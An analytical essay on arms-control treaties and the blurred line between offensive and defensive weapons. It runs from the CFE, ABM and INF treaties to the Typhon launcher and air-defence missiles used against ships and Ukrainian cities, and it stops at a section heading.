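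The ceilings alone would have allowed either side to mass its whole quota on the border, so the treaty divided the area into nested zones. In the innermost zone, which covered Germany, the Low Countries, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, each alliance could keep no more than 7,500 tanks in active units. An alliance that wanted its full 20,000 tanks also had to put at least 3,500 of them in storage. Distance and storage both lengthen conversion time. A tank in a depot a thousand kilometres away can still join an invasion, but moving it by rail takes days and satellites can detect the trains.

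One article of the treaty limited each alliance to 740 armoured bridge-laying vehicles in active units. Bridging equipment is one of the few items that scholars have called offensive in practice, and the negotiators seem to have agreed, though they did not use the word. They set no ceiling on anti-aircraft missiles, even though Egypt's 1973 attack had depended on these as well as on bridging equipment.

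The Soviet Union tried to get some of its weapons exempted as defensive. During the talks it wanted to leave out its air-defence fighters. NATO refused, since many of them could also carry bombs, and the final ceiling covered them. After signing, Soviet officials assigned three motor-rifle divisions to the navy for coastal defence and argued that the limits no longer applied to their equipment. But according to *Article III*, an analysis on the Federation of American Scientists website, the counting rule covered all equipment of the five types in the area, whichever organisation held it, unless a specific exception applied. Even internal security forces could keep only 1,000 armoured infantry fighting vehicles outside the count. In June 1991 the Soviet Union agreed to cut as much equipment as the disputed units held. If the treaty had exempted defensive forces, the other parties would have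 had to argue about what those divisions were for.

Each state reported the structure of its land, air and air-defence commands and the number and location of the weapons the treaty limited, as FAS's *Letter of Transmittal* describes. Inspectors could then count the weapons on site. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that they also made challenge inspections and watched the destruction of surplus weapons. By the end of the reduction period in 1995, the parties had destroyed or converted more than 50,000 pieces of equipment. The encyclopedia entry *CFE Treaty* says that the cuts fell mainly on Soviet forces and hardly affected NATO, and that this would have been inconceivable if the Cold War had not been nearly over. Before signing, the Soviet Union had also moved tens of thousands of weapons east of the Urals, where no ceiling applied.

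The treaty failed because the parties disagreed over where Russia could station troops. Russia exceeded its limits in the Caucasus during the first Chechen war, and the parties redrew that zone in 1996. They signed an adapted treaty in 1999 to replace the two-alliance structure, but NATO members would not ratify it while Russian troops remained in Georgia and Moldova. Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and withdrew in November 2023, when the NATO members suspended their own participation. Before its second invasion of Ukraine, in February 2022, Russia had massed well over 100,000 troops near the border, and other governments had to follow the build-up by satellite and other intelligence, without the treaty's inspections.

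### Non-offensive defence

In the 1970s and 1980s, a school of peace researchers argued that a country could defend itself with forces that were visibly unfit for invasion. They called this non-offensive, or non-provocative, defence. Randall Forsberg, the American who drafted the 1980 call for a freeze on nuclear weapons, proposed in 1984 that countries limit their armed forces, in stages, to national defence. Horst Afheldt in West Germany designed networks of light infantry with anti-tank missiles. In Copenhagen, Bjørn Møller edited the school's newsletter and wrote several of its standard books.

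Most of these writers accepted that a tank or a gun can be used to attack or defend, and they applied the distinction between offence and defence to whole forces. An army that invades needs tanks, artillery that can keep up with them, mobile air defence, bridges, and enough trucks to carry fuel and ammunition for hundreds of kilometres. Without the bridges and trucks, its tanks can still counter-attack near their own depots but can't go much further. An observer therefore can't tell from one tank whether an army is equipped to invade, but can learn a good deal from the equipment that accompanies it.

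The Danish researcher Anders Boserup stated the goal as a pair of inequalities. Let *D* be the strength of a state's forces when they defend their own territory, and *O* their strength when they attack the other side's. Two states, A and B, are both secure if

*D*(A) > *O*(B) and *D*(B) > *O*(A).

Suppose two identical armies each have a defensive strength (*D*) of 100 and an offensive strength (*O*) of 120. They are evenly balanced, but each can conquer the other. If both exchange some of their tanks and bridges for obstacles and anti-tank missiles, so that each now has a *D* of 110 and an *O* of 60, both are safe. This exchange doesn't require anyone to classify tanks as offensive or defensive, because every tank counts towards both *D* and *O*. The two strengths are hard to measure, however, because they depend on terrain, surprise and training. Analysts would estimate them from war games,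 and a general staff that feared an attack could always produce a more pessimistic estimate.

A West German study group around Lutz Unterseher proposed a design that was easier to observe, called the spider and the web. The web was a network of infantry, sensors, communications and supply depots spread over the country, and the spiders were armoured units that moved quickly within it. Because the depots did not move, a spider that crossed the frontier would leave most of its supplies and information behind. An inspector could therefore look for mobile depots, which would let the spiders operate farther from the web.

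These ideas reached Moscow. In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev told the UN General Assembly that the Soviet Union would withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, along with assault-landing and river-crossing units, and would reorganise the remaining divisions to make them clearly defensive. The inclusion of river-crossing units suggests that whoever chose the cuts had considered what an invasion needs. It is harder to judge how much the researchers influenced the CFE Treaty itself, because NATO had long wanted to reduce the number of Soviet tanks for its own reasons.

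Retaking lost ground is the hard problem for this school. A force that can drive an invader 50 kilometres back to the border can usually continue for another 50. Its supporters replied that counter-attacks could be short and rely on supplies kept at home. That works if the country is deep and the lost ground is near its depots, but not for an isolated province or an ally across an ocean. To defend West Germany, American forces had to be able to cross the Atlantic with their supplies, and a force that can do that can also intervene elsewhere.

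An air-defence battery that depends on fixed depots would fit this scheme well, but it could still cover an attack just across the border, as Egypt's missiles did in 1973.

Rebuilding an army takes longer than a halt of a few weeks, but monitors could use the school's method of looking at combinations much sooner. A brigade that keeps its anti-aircraft missiles switched on while its bridges and fuel trucks stay in a distant depot is less ready to attack than one that has brought its bridges and trucks forward.

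### Why two governments limited their defences

The Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin said in 1967 that systems which prevent an attack do not cause an arms race. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, thought they did, because each side would build more missiles to overwhelm the other's defences. The two governments adopted the American view in the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), whose preamble describes limits on defences as "a substantial factor in curbing the race in strategic offensive arms".

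Missile interceptors were also dangerous in a crisis because they would be much more useful to a side that struck first. Suppose each side has 2,000 nuclear warheads, and one side has interceptors that can stop 200. If the other side attacks with everything, 1,800 warheads get through and the interceptors make almost no difference. But if the side with interceptors strikes first and destroys 90 per cent of the other side's warheads, only 200 remain for retaliation, and the interceptors could stop them all. Real interceptors would do worse than this, but they would still give a large advantage to the side that struck first.

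A weapon that can hit only incoming missiles, over its owner's territory, would pass a strict test for defensive design because its target class and trigger are defensive. It might still make an attack more tempting, and all of the danger lies in this enabling effect. Jervis treats secure nuclear retaliation as equivalent to an advantage for the defence, since an attack makes no sense if the attacker will be destroyed in turn. A shield against retaliation removes that advantage.

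The treaty forbade either country to defend its whole territory. It allowed each country two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, each with a radius of 150 kilometres and no more than 100 interceptors. According to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*, the sites had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart so that they could not grow into a regional defence. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one site each. The Soviet Union kept its site around Moscow, and the United States chose a silo field in North Dakota, which it closed in 1976. Defending silos was arguably safer for both countries, because it protected the missiles that would retaliate and left the cities exposed.

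Several other articles lengthened conversion time. The parties could not develop, test or deploy defences that were mobile on land or based at sea, in the air or in space. They could not build launchers that fired more than one interceptor at a time, or systems for reloading quickly. Large radars took the longest to build, so the treaty restricted their location. New early-warning radars had to be on the edge of the country and face outward, because a radar deep inland could help guide interceptors over the whole territory. In 1983 American satellites found an inland radar, not yet switched on, near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, and in 1989 the Soviet foreign minister admitted that it was a violation.

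### Testing "in an ABM mode"

The Soviet Union also had thousands of air-defence missiles for use against bombers. If engineers could upgrade them to hit ballistic missiles, the limit of 100 interceptors would mean little. Article VI therefore required the parties not to give other missiles, launchers or radars the capability to counter strategic missiles, "and not to test them in an ABM mode". An outsider can only estimate what a weapon can do, but may be able to observe a test.

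In April 1972 the American delegation gave examples of what it would count as such a test: a flight against a target with the trajectory of a strategic ballistic missile, a flight to an altitude that made no sense for shooting at aircraft, and a flight alongside a test of an ABM interceptor or radar at the same range. Another country can detect such flights with satellites, radars and listening posts. The treaty relied on these "national technical means" and forbade interference with them. FAS's record of the negotiations includes a Soviet statement of May 1972 that such means could identify the existing test ranges.

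In 1973 and 1974, American intelligence observed the radar of the S-200, a Soviet air-defence system, tracking ballistic missiles during test flights. The United States raised the matter in early 1975 in the commission that the treaty had created for disputes. Soviet officials replied that no air-defence radar had been tested in an ABM mode, and that the treaty permitted the use of radars for range safety and instrumentation. The tracking stopped soon afterwards. The Soviets may well have learned nothing useful from it, but the United States could see it and object before a whole air-defence network gained the ability to counter ballistic missiles.

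A testing rule works because armed forces are reluctant to rely on a weapon that has never done its job, but it works less well when a test at reduced performance is informative enough. The Heritage Foundation's *Weighing the Evidence*, a paper in favour of President Reagan's missile-defence programme, objected that a strict reading of the treaty prevented an airborne optical sensor from reaching full anti-missile performance in tests. The treaty's supporters would have replied that the rule was meant to prevent this. Still, such a sensor could go through years of permitted trials, which would give its engineers, but nobody else, a fair idea of its full performance.

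The Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* notes that the treaty limited strategic missile defences but had no precise line dividing them from theatre defences. This had become a problem by the 1990s, because the United States wanted theatre defences against shorter-range missiles like the ones Iraq had fired in 1991. Disarmament Diplomacy's *Agreements on ABM & START Treaties* (1997) records that the United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine signed agreements in New York that September. The agreements drew the line by the target used in tests, so a theatre defence could not be tested against a missile that flew faster than 5 kilometres a second or further than 3,500 kilometres. Meeting this condition was enough to show compliance if the interceptor flew no faster than 3 kilometres a second. The same target limits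 applied to faster interceptors, but the parties did not agree on whether those interceptors complied.

These agreements never entered into force, and the United States left the ABM Treaty in June 2002. A later test illustrates the gap they would have left. The SM-3 Block IIA is an American interceptor designed mainly to stop medium- and intermediate-range missiles. In November 2020 it destroyed a target representing an intercontinental missile, the first test of that kind. Until then, it would have counted as a theatre defence based on its testing history, although it presumably already had much the same capability.

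Autonomous weapons would widen this gap. Missile engineers need a long flight over a test range to find out whether an interceptor can hit a new kind of target. But programmers who want a drone to recognise trucks as well as other drones can do much of their testing on recorded video and in simulation, which satellites cannot observe.

### The interceptor exemption of 1987

The INF Treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to eliminate all their ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional. They destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. A long-range interceptor is also a ground-launched missile, so Article VII exempted any ballistic missile of a type "developed and tested solely to intercept and counter" objects in the air or in space (Nuclear Threat Initiative, *INF Treaty Text*, 1987).

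This is a defensive-only rule based on target class and history, and the word "solely" makes it strict. Because the exemption belongs to the type, one test against a target on the ground would remove it from every missile of that type, including those already in service. A government that valued its interceptors would therefore have a reason never to test them against ground targets, although losing the exemption would matter only if the missile had a range of at least 500 kilometres. "Developed" refers to the designers' intent, which a foreign inspector could hardly check, so inspectors had to rely mainly on the test record.

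The treaty also used tests to define the range of a ballistic missile, which counted as the greatest distance it had flown in a test. Russia used this rule in 2012, when it flew its RS-26 missile about 5,800 kilometres, just past the treaty's upper limit. That made the RS-26 legally an intercontinental missile, and Russia could then test it over about 2,000 kilometres. The drafters chose a better method for cruise missiles, defining range as the distance a missile could fly in its standard design before running out of fuel, regardless of how far anyone had chosen to fly it.

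Cruise missiles had a different loophole. A government could test a sea- or air-launched cruise missile from land if it used a fixed launcher kept solely for tests and distinguishable from launchers for ground-based missiles. In November 2018 the American director of national intelligence, Dan Coats, said Russia had exploited this by flying its 9M729 missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, and then less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Each test could look permissible on its own, but by his account the two together produced a banned weapon. Russia denied that the missile could fly more than 500 kilometres.

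The United States announced its withdrawal from the INF Treaty in October 2018, citing Russian violations, and gave formal notice the following February. The treaty lapsed on 2 August 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019). Chekov (2024), in *Five Years without the INF Treaty*, lists the treaty's limited scope and bilateral nature among its controversial aspects. China was not a party and could build the missiles that the United States and Russia had given up.

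### Aegis Ashore and the Mk 41 launcher

Russia made a counter-charge about Aegis Ashore, a land-based version of the missile-defence system on American destroyers and cruisers. The United States built it with Mk 41 cells, the vertical launch cells set into the ships' decks. On the ships, each cell takes a missile in a sealed canister, and a crew can load air-defence missiles, SM-3 interceptors or Tomahawk cruise missiles for attacking targets on land. The first Aegis Ashore site, at Deveselu in Romania, opened in 2016 with room for 24 SM-3s. A second followed at Redzikowo in Poland.

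Moscow argued that the United States had deployed launchers for banned missiles, because a launcher that fires Tomahawks at sea can also fire them from Romania. Article VII exempted interceptors like the SM-3, so the dispute was about the launcher.

The United States replied that the launcher at Deveselu shared some structural parts with the one on ships but was not the same. The Deveselu launcher lacked the software, fire-control hardware and other support equipment needed to launch a Tomahawk. The United States had never tested it with a ground-launched cruise missile, and its agreements with Romania and Poland allowed only missile defence at the sites.

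The Americans had the better case on the wording of the treaty. A launcher counted as a launcher of banned missiles if one of its type had "contained or launched" such a missile, and a Tomahawk on a ship is a sea-launched missile, which the treaty did not limit. But the legality of the launchers at Deveselu also depended on what counted as one "type". If they were the same type as the Mk 41, a single Tomahawk fired from a Mk 41 on land, outside the exception for test launchers, would have made them all illegal. If they were a different type, the same shot would not have affected their legality, however easy they were to convert.

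On 18 August 2019, sixteen days after the INF Treaty lapsed, the United States launched a Tomahawk from a Mk 41 launcher on a trailer on San Nicolas Island, off California. The missile flew more than 500 kilometres. The Pentagon confirmed that the launcher was a Mk 41, but said that the system differed from Aegis Ashore, which it described as purely defensive and unable to fire a Tomahawk. Vladimir Putin said that the Aegis Ashore sites in Romania and Poland would need only a software change to fire Tomahawks, and doubted that Washington would tell even its European allies about the change.

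The test settled less than either side suggested. It showed that Mk 41 cells can launch a Tomahawk from land, as most engineers probably expected, but not how long a crew at Deveselu would need to install the missing control equipment, load the missiles and prepare flight plans. A Russian planner would want to know that conversion time. The sixteen days do not measure it, because preparations had begun earlier. Russia Matters, a Harvard project, notes that Congress had already authorised $58 million for research on a road-mobile missile in the banned range, and had asked the Pentagon what it would cost to convert existing systems, including missile-defence interceptors.

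One practical argument against the Russian fear is that 24 Tomahawks at a fixed, well-known site in Romania would add little to an attack, since a single American destroyer has at least 90 launch cells and can hide at sea. Russia also had reasons to keep making the complaint, which served as a reply to the American charge about its 9M729 missile. An inspection would have answered the complaint better than an argument about Russia's motives, but the INF Treaty's inspections had ended in 2001.

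The United States eventually offered something similar in a written reply to Russia, which *El País* published in February 2022. It proposed to let Russia confirm that there were no Tomahawks at the two sites, in return for visits to two missile bases in Russia. Russia invaded Ukraine that month, and the idea went no further. A visit would have shown what was in the cells that day. To rule out a quick change afterwards, inspectors would have had to return often or leave seals and cameras on the canisters.

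### Typhon

After the treaty ended, the US Army built Typhon, a land launcher for both kinds of missile. It is a truck-towed container with vertical cells derived from the Mk 41. It fires the Tomahawk and the SM-6, an air defence missile that the US Navy has also used against ships. In *Tiefschlagfähigkeit*, a German trade article about long-range strike, Linnemann (2026) shows Typhon launching an SM-6 and notes that the Tomahawk fits the same launcher.

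The Army bought Typhon to strike ships and targets on land, and it can use the SM-6 as well as the Tomahawk for this, so the SM-6 is not the system's defensive half. An SM-6 flies a few hundred kilometres and a Tomahawk more than 1,600, but anyone watching from outside the container would struggle to tell which was loaded.

The US Army has deployed its Typhon missile launcher across the western Pacific since 2024. DeCamp (2026), in *Okinawa Town Strongly Protests Deployment of US Typhon Missile Launcher*, for the campaigning site Antiwar.com, reports that the launcher sent to the Philippines that year is still there. In July 2025 American troops fired an SM-6 from a Typhon in northern Australia, the system's first live firing outside the continental United States. A Typhon was deployed to Japan that September, and China protested, as Chavez (2025) reported in *China bristles at US Army’s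 Typhon missile launcher in Japan*. In February 2026 Gomez (2026) reported plans for more launchers in *US to send more missile launchers to the Philippines despite China’s alarm*. Three months later the Army fired a Tomahawk from a Typhon during an exercise in the Philippines. One official told Chavez (2026), in *US Army fires Tomahawk missile from new Typhon launcher during Philippines drill*, that the missile could hit a chosen window from far away.

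Germany may become the first foreign buyer. An earlier agreement to station American long-range missiles there was cancelled under President Trump, according to n-tv's *Pistorius sieht Bewegung bei Tomahawk-Gesprächen mit USA* (2026). In July 2026 Berlin decided to buy Tomahawks itself and keep them on German soil, according to Defense News' *Germany to buy US Tomahawks in shift toward own long-range capability* (2026). Hoffmann's *Germany's Tomahawk Procurement* (2026) estimates that the €3.4 billion set aside would pay for three Typhon batteries (12 launchers) and about 400 missiles. By early October the two governments had signed a letter of intent but no contract, and even on Hoffmann's optimistic assumptions the first missiles would arrive only by 2030. The US Army plans three more batteries of its own by 2028.

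China's foreign ministry called Typhon "a strategic offensive weapon" in September, in remarks carried by Xinhua's *China urges Japan to stop any attempt at "remilitarization"* (2026). Russia had sent Japan a protest note on 3 September, which Global Times' *Japan’s deployment of Typhon missile system another example of Japan’s accelerated remilitarization* (2026) quotes. Both governments have large missile forces and an interest in keeping American missiles away, but their description fits Typhon's design better than Russia's charge fitted Aegis Ashore. A Tomahawk in southern Japan can reach mainland China without anyone moving the launcher, changing its software or adding equipment. That is true whether or not Japan and the United States want it there to deter an attack.

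The latest deployment depends on the distinction between a weapon in use and one in storage. After exercises on Kyushu ended in September 2026, Japanese officials announced that the Typhon there would go to Kadena, an American air base on Okinawa. The local mayor protested that no storage period had been given and that the arrangement could become permanent, according to Xinhua's *Town in Japan's Okinawa protests planned storage of U.S. Typhon missile system* (2026). The launcher had arrived by 23 October. Sputnik's *美军“堤丰”系统运抵日本冲绳嘉手纳基地* (2026), from a Russian state outlet relaying Japan's Kyodo news agency, reports that the Okinawa Defense Bureau said the deployment was not permanent and the system's operating unit would not be stationed there. Under the CFE Treaty, stored weapons were kept in declared depots that inspectors could visit, whereas the bureau would not say how many launchers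 had come to Kadena, and a crew could reach them by air within a day.

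## Air-defence missiles fired at ships, ground targets and a satellite

Typhon crews can fire the SM-6 at aircraft or ships. Many other air-defence missiles also have a second use, and armed forces have fired them at a patrol boat, at cities and once at a satellite. Whether a missile can hit such targets, and how well, depends mainly on how it finds them.

### How an air-defence missile finds its target

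The Nike Historical Society's *System History and Description* (December 1960) lists three basic guidance methods. In command guidance, ground radars track both the target and the missile, and the battery steers the missile by radio. A beam rider follows a radar beam that the crew keeps pointed at the target. A homing missile steers towards light, heat or radar waves coming from the target and becomes more accurate as it gets closer.

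A missile with a semi-active radar seeker follows the reflections from a target illuminated by a radar on the ground or the ship, which has to keep the target in view until the end of the flight. An active seeker has its own small radar, so the missile can finish the attack alone. Many long-range missiles spend most of the flight on inertial navigation, in which gyroscopes and accelerometers measure the missile's movement, while the battery sends corrections by radio. A satellite-navigation receiver can also correct the missile's position, which is most useful if the target has fixed coordinates.

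A proximity fuse sets off the warhead as the missile passes close to an aircraft, so the missile doesn't have to hit it. The warhead throws out metal fragments, which easily tear through an aircraft's thin skin but do much less damage to concrete or a ship's hull.

Ships are the easiest surface targets for an air-defence missile. A ship is a large metal object on a fairly flat background, so a good radar seeker can pick it out from the sea. A building stands among many other objects that reflect radar, so the crew usually has to give the missile coordinates instead. This works only if the target is stationary. The error also grows with distance, because small inertial navigation errors add up once the missile is out of radio contact.

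The curve of the Earth also shortens a missile's range against surface targets. A radar antenna 15 metres above the sea can in principle detect an aircraft at 10,000 metres from over 400 kilometres away, but it can detect a ship with a 10-metre superstructure only within about 30 kilometres. A missile may have enough fuel to go much further, but something else has to find the ship and guide the missile beyond that distance.

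### Talos and Nike Hercules

Talos was a United States naval missile in service from 1958 to 1979. *The Unified Talos* (Dean, 1982) describes three uses of the final version besides shooting at aircraft. Against a ship, the missile climbed and then dived on the target, fast enough to do extensive damage even without a warhead. Against targets on shore, it could carry a nuclear warhead up to 40 nautical miles (74 km), and its accuracy depended partly on how well the crew knew their own ship's position and drift. It could also home on an enemy radar's emissions from up to 120 nautical miles (222 km) away, if the crew knew the radar's frequency and pulse rate.

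The planners of the US Army's Nike Hercules wanted a missile that could destroy whole formations of bombers, and from the beginning they included attacks on ground targets as a secondary requirement. The Nike Historical Society's *Nike-Hercules Systems Capabilities* gives a maximum range of 100 nautical miles (185 km) for a nuclear attack on the ground, compared with 137 km against aircraft. Command guidance made the second role fairly easy to add. The battery's computer already steered the missile to a calculated point and ordered the warhead to explode there, and that point could also be above a ground target such as a railway junction.

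The ground-attack role mattered only where the missile could reach enemy territory. A Nike Hercules battery outside Chicago had only American territory and Lake Michigan within range. NATO also deployed the missile in West Germany, where a battery could have hit East Germany with the same equipment. In both places a nuclear warhead made up for poor accuracy, which is one reason these early examples provide little evidence of how well a conventional air-defence missile can attack ground targets.

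### A patrol boat, a satellite and a frigate

The US Navy replaced Talos and two other missiles with a single modular family, the Standard Missile (Elliott and Mason, *Standard Missile*, 2018). Navy crews fired the SM-1, a missile from this family, at an Iranian vessel in 1988. On 14 April that year, a mine blew a hole in the frigate USS *Samuel B. Roberts* in the Persian Gulf and severely injured ten sailors (Naval History and Heritage Command, *Operation Praying Mantis*). Four days later, the Navy retaliated by attacking Iranian oil platforms used as surveillance posts.

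One of the American commanders wrote in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Operation Praying Mantis* (1989) that an Iranian patrol boat, the *Joshan*, approached three American ships and ignored repeated warnings. When the Americans said they would sink it, its captain fired his last Harpoon anti-ship missile, which missed. Two of the ships fired back four SM-1s, all of which hit. A fifth also hit, but the Americans still needed gunfire to sink the boat. The commander recommended the SM-1 for any fight within line of sight because it was fast, although he said it had performed worse in his earlier experience.

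A rule that allowed the SM-1 to engage only aircraft would have forbidden this reply, while a rule that allowed fire at anything that had just attacked would have permitted it. The second rule sounds more sensible, but it would have taken a separate order to stop the American ships from setting out that morning on a reprisal, with orders to sink an Iranian frigate if they could find one.

It took much longer to turn the SM-3, which intercepts ballistic missiles in space, against a satellite. In early 2008 a failed American reconnaissance satellite was falling out of orbit with a tank of toxic hydrazine fuel. Day's *Burning Frost, the view from the ground* reports that President Bush was briefed on the options on 8 January. The cruiser USS *Lake Erie* destroyed the satellite 43 days later, on 20 February.

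*Satellite Shootdown*, a Navy account by Antonelli, describes the preparations. The satellite was higher, faster and much colder than the missiles targeted in earlier tests, and the cold was a problem because the SM-3's seeker detects heat. Engineers rewrote hundreds of lines of code and ran tens of thousands of analyses, and trainers prepared the crews of three ships. The Missile Defense Agency's *One-Time Mission* adds that three missiles had to be modified. Afterwards the Navy restored the ships' normal software and sent the unfired missiles back to the factory for "de-modification".

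Admiral Mike Mullen, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that the shot threatened no country and had required substantial modifications, as Satellite Today (2008) reported. Others doubted the official motive. The Federation of American Scientists pointed out that about 70 tons of debris fall from orbit each year without hurting anyone or prompting an operation to stop it. Even if the Navy undid the changes to its ships, a second conversion would probably take less than 43 days, because the engineers now knew which changes worked.

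The SM-6 needed even fewer changes. In January 2016 one sank the decommissioned frigate USS *Reuben James* off Hawaii, the first time an SM-6 had destroyed a ship, according to *U.S. Navy Is Turning Anti-Aircraft and Cruise Missiles into Ship Killers* (Dillow, 2016). Raytheon's programme director told the journalist Patrick Durrant that the new role required only a software patch, with no change to the hardware. The ship sends the missile a signal that selects the right part of its program. Raytheon also told reporters that a new version would add satellite navigation, so older SM-6s may not perform equally well against every surface target.

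If the director's description is right, a crew can convert an SM-6 that has the patch in the time it takes to send a signal. Nobody outside the ship would see the change, and for a while few people knew it was possible. When USNI News asked a senior official about an anti-ship SM-6 in 2015, he replied, "you will never get anyone to confirm that" (*SecDef Carter Confirms Navy Developing Supersonic Anti-Ship Missile for Cruisers, Destroyers*, 2016). Defence Secretary Ashton Carter confirmed it in February 2016. He called the missile "basically a twofer" in a speech quoted in The National Interest's *Sinking Enemy Warships* (2016), and put its range against ships at more than 200 nautical miles (370 km).

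The Navy wanted this capability for a plan it called "distributed lethality", which would spread anti-ship weapons across the fleet so that an enemy had to worry about every ship, not only the aircraft carriers. Since the Cold War it had filled its destroyers and cruisers mainly with air-defence missiles and land-attack Tomahawks. A new anti-ship missile would have cost money to develop and taken launch cells from both. The SM-6 could be fired at ships from cells that already held it for air defence. The Navy also adapted the Tomahawk to hit ships. According to War on the Rocks, the surface fleet went within a year from 50 ships with missiles that could reach 75 miles to 90 ships with an anti-ship missile that could reach nearly 1,000 miles.

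Distributed lethality works better if an enemy cannot tell which ships are prepared to attack. A halt would need this to be clear, since each side would want to know that the other's missiles were only for use against aircraft. The United States is unlikely to separate the missiles' offensive and defensive roles soon. In October 2026 the Navy agreed to buy up to $25 billion worth of SM-6s, which The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Orders $25 Billion Worth of Missile Interceptors* describes as "multipurpose". A month later, *AIM-174B Long-Range Missile Packed With Glide Munitions Teased, New Details Shared* (Trevithick, 2026) reported on a concept for filling the nose of the SM-6's air-launched version with gliding munitions first designed for howitzers.

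Much older missiles can hit ships too. Ukraine fired two modernised S-125s, a Soviet type that entered service in 1961, at a 2,960-ton barge in the Black Sea. Its defence ministry said both hit and the barge sank, according to CSIS's *Ukraine Tests Surface-to-Air Missiles as Antiship Weapon*. The test showed that the missile could reach and damage a ship, but not how well it would work against a warship, which, unlike a barge, can dodge, jam a radar or shoot back.

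### Russian strikes on Ukrainian cities

Russia has used air-defence missiles against the ground on a much larger scale. The S-300 is a family of long-range air-defence systems that the Soviet Union adopted in 1979, and the S-400 is its successor. TWZ's *Russia Now Firing S-300 Surface-To-Air Missiles At Land Targets In Ukraine* quotes a 2011 Belarusian article that says the designers gave the S-300 the ability to hit stationary ground targets from the start. Soviet crews rarely practised this because the missiles were too expensive and the army had plenty of ordinary ground-to-ground missiles.

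Belarus first tried the surface mode in 2011. Its version could hit ground targets up to 120 km away, compared with about 90 km for aircraft, and the guidance, not the motor, set the limit. That May, three Russian regiments fired five S-300 missiles at ground targets on the Telemba range, and the Russian military said that all five hit. EMPR.media's *Russia’s S-400 Arsenal* cautions that crews on a test range know the coordinates in advance. Other countries still learned from the exercise that the mode existed and that Russian crews had practised it. The exercise didn't breach the INF Treaty, then in force, because the missiles flew much less than 500 km and so didn't need the exemption for interceptors.

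The first reports of such attacks on Ukraine came in July 2022. Vitaly Kim, the governor of the Mykolaiv region, said that Russia had fired 12 S-300 missiles at targets there, and that they were inaccurate even though the Russians had added satellite guidance. EMPR.media gives the toll of three later attacks:

| Date | Place | Missiles fired | Killed | Injured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2022 | Zaporizhzhia | 16 | 32 | 118 |
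| 14 April 2023 | Sloviansk | 8 | 15 | 24 |
| 21 October 2023 | Novyi Korotych, near Kharkiv | 2 | 8 | 15 |

In Zaporizhzhia, four of the missiles struck near a car market and a convoy of civilian vehicles carrying humanitarian aid. At Novyi Korotych, the missiles hit a postal terminal. These places are close to the front or the Russian border, so Russia could use launchers that were already nearby, and people on the ground had little time to take shelter.

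On 14 January 2023 missiles hit Kyiv before the warning system had given proper notice. Photographs of the fragments showed the markings of a 48N6DM, a missile for the S-400, and Ukrainian specialists concluded that it had flown more than 200 km from the north. EMPR.media treats their conclusion as a well-grounded assessment, not an established fact, because the investigators never published their full findings.

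Russia then began rebuilding old missiles in large numbers. Ukraine first showed fragments of one, the RM-48U, after an attack on 20 January 2026. The RM-48U was originally a practice target made from expired air-defence missiles. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Uses RM-48U Target Missiles in Ground Strikes Against Ukraine* could not establish whether the first one carried a warhead or served as a decoy. By June, Ukrainian military intelligence was counting the type as a strike missile. Romanenko (2026) reported in *Russia can launch up to 100 ballistic missiles against Ukraine per month* that the agency estimated Russia had made more than 200 in 2025 and planned over 480 for 2026, compared with up to 700 Iskanders, Russia's main short-range ballistic missile.

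In September the same agency published the missile's design. LB.ua's *Intelligence Releases Details of Russia’s RM-48U Missile Used to Strike Ukraine* (2026) gives it a range of up to 400 km and a 199 kg warhead. Russia has set up two kinds of unit to fire it. One guides the missile by radio commands from the S-400's radar, which limits it to targets within the radar's reach. The other, which Russia uses in most cases, guides it by satellite navigation. A launcher in the second kind of unit serves as ordinary missile artillery, even if it looks like part of an air-defence battery.

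Kyiv and its surroundings were the main target of four large attacks on 2 July, 6 July, 1 August and 5 August 2026. The Ukrainian air force recorded 98 missiles in its combined category for Iskanders and S-400s, and shot down five of them. Nobody has published how many of the 98 were S-400s. A shortage of interceptors for the American Patriot system explains much of the low success rate, since few other Ukrainian weapons can stop missiles this fast. According to VnExpress' *Ukraine 'không chặn được loạt tên lửa S-400, Zircon' nhằm vào Kiev* (2026), Russia fired several more converted S-400 missiles and at least one Zircon hypersonic missile at Kyiv on the night of 25–26 November, and Ukraine apparently intercepted none of them.

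No outsider has a reliable figure for the accuracy of these missiles. The standard measure is the radius of a circle in which half of the shots land, and EMPR.media found no verified figure for it, although the press sometimes prints exact ones. Strikes on cities don't provide one either, because when a missile hits a block of flats, observers can rarely tell whether the crew missed a factory, aimed at the flats or aimed only at the district. Satellite navigation should make the RM-48U more accurate than the older missiles at long range, but jamming can interfere with it. Better accuracy may make little difference to people in a city, because a heavy missile that scatters fragments is dangerous wherever it comes down.

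### Shortage or convenience

When the strikes began in 2022, many people thought they showed that Russia was running out of missiles built for ground attack. TWZ found this plausible, because sanctions were affecting the supply of parts and the Pentagon and others had reported that Russian stocks were falling. It also suggested a more ordinary reason, that when a target is beyond artillery range and an S-300 battery is nearby, firing the S-300 is quicker than arranging a cruise missile strike. Many of the older rounds were of little use for air defence anyway.

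Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, said it was "premature" to conclude that Russia was short of missiles. In Forces News' *Why is Russia using surface-to-air missiles to hit ground targets?* he suggested that some targets might not have been worth a precision missile, or that the S-300 was the best weapon available to a local commander.

Later evidence supports a modified version of the shortage argument, in which Russia did not run out of Iskanders but its factories could not build many more of them. Militarnyi's *Strikes Against the Military Industry and Sanctions Derail Russia’s Plans* reports Ukrainian estimates that Russia kept a fairly steady reserve of 200 to 250 Iskanders from July 2025 to April 2026. Euromaidan Press' *Russia more than doubles production of converted SAMs* describes the RM-48U as a way around the production limit.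 If Russia meets both of its production plans for 2026, it will produce more than two-thirds as many converted missiles as new Iskanders. Convenience probably explains much of the early use near the front, but it doesn't explain why Russia has a production line for converted missiles.

This matters for a halt because a production line and special units will still exist when the fighting stops, even if any shortage has ended. Russia would have a reason to describe them as air defence.

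### Built-in modes and improvised ones

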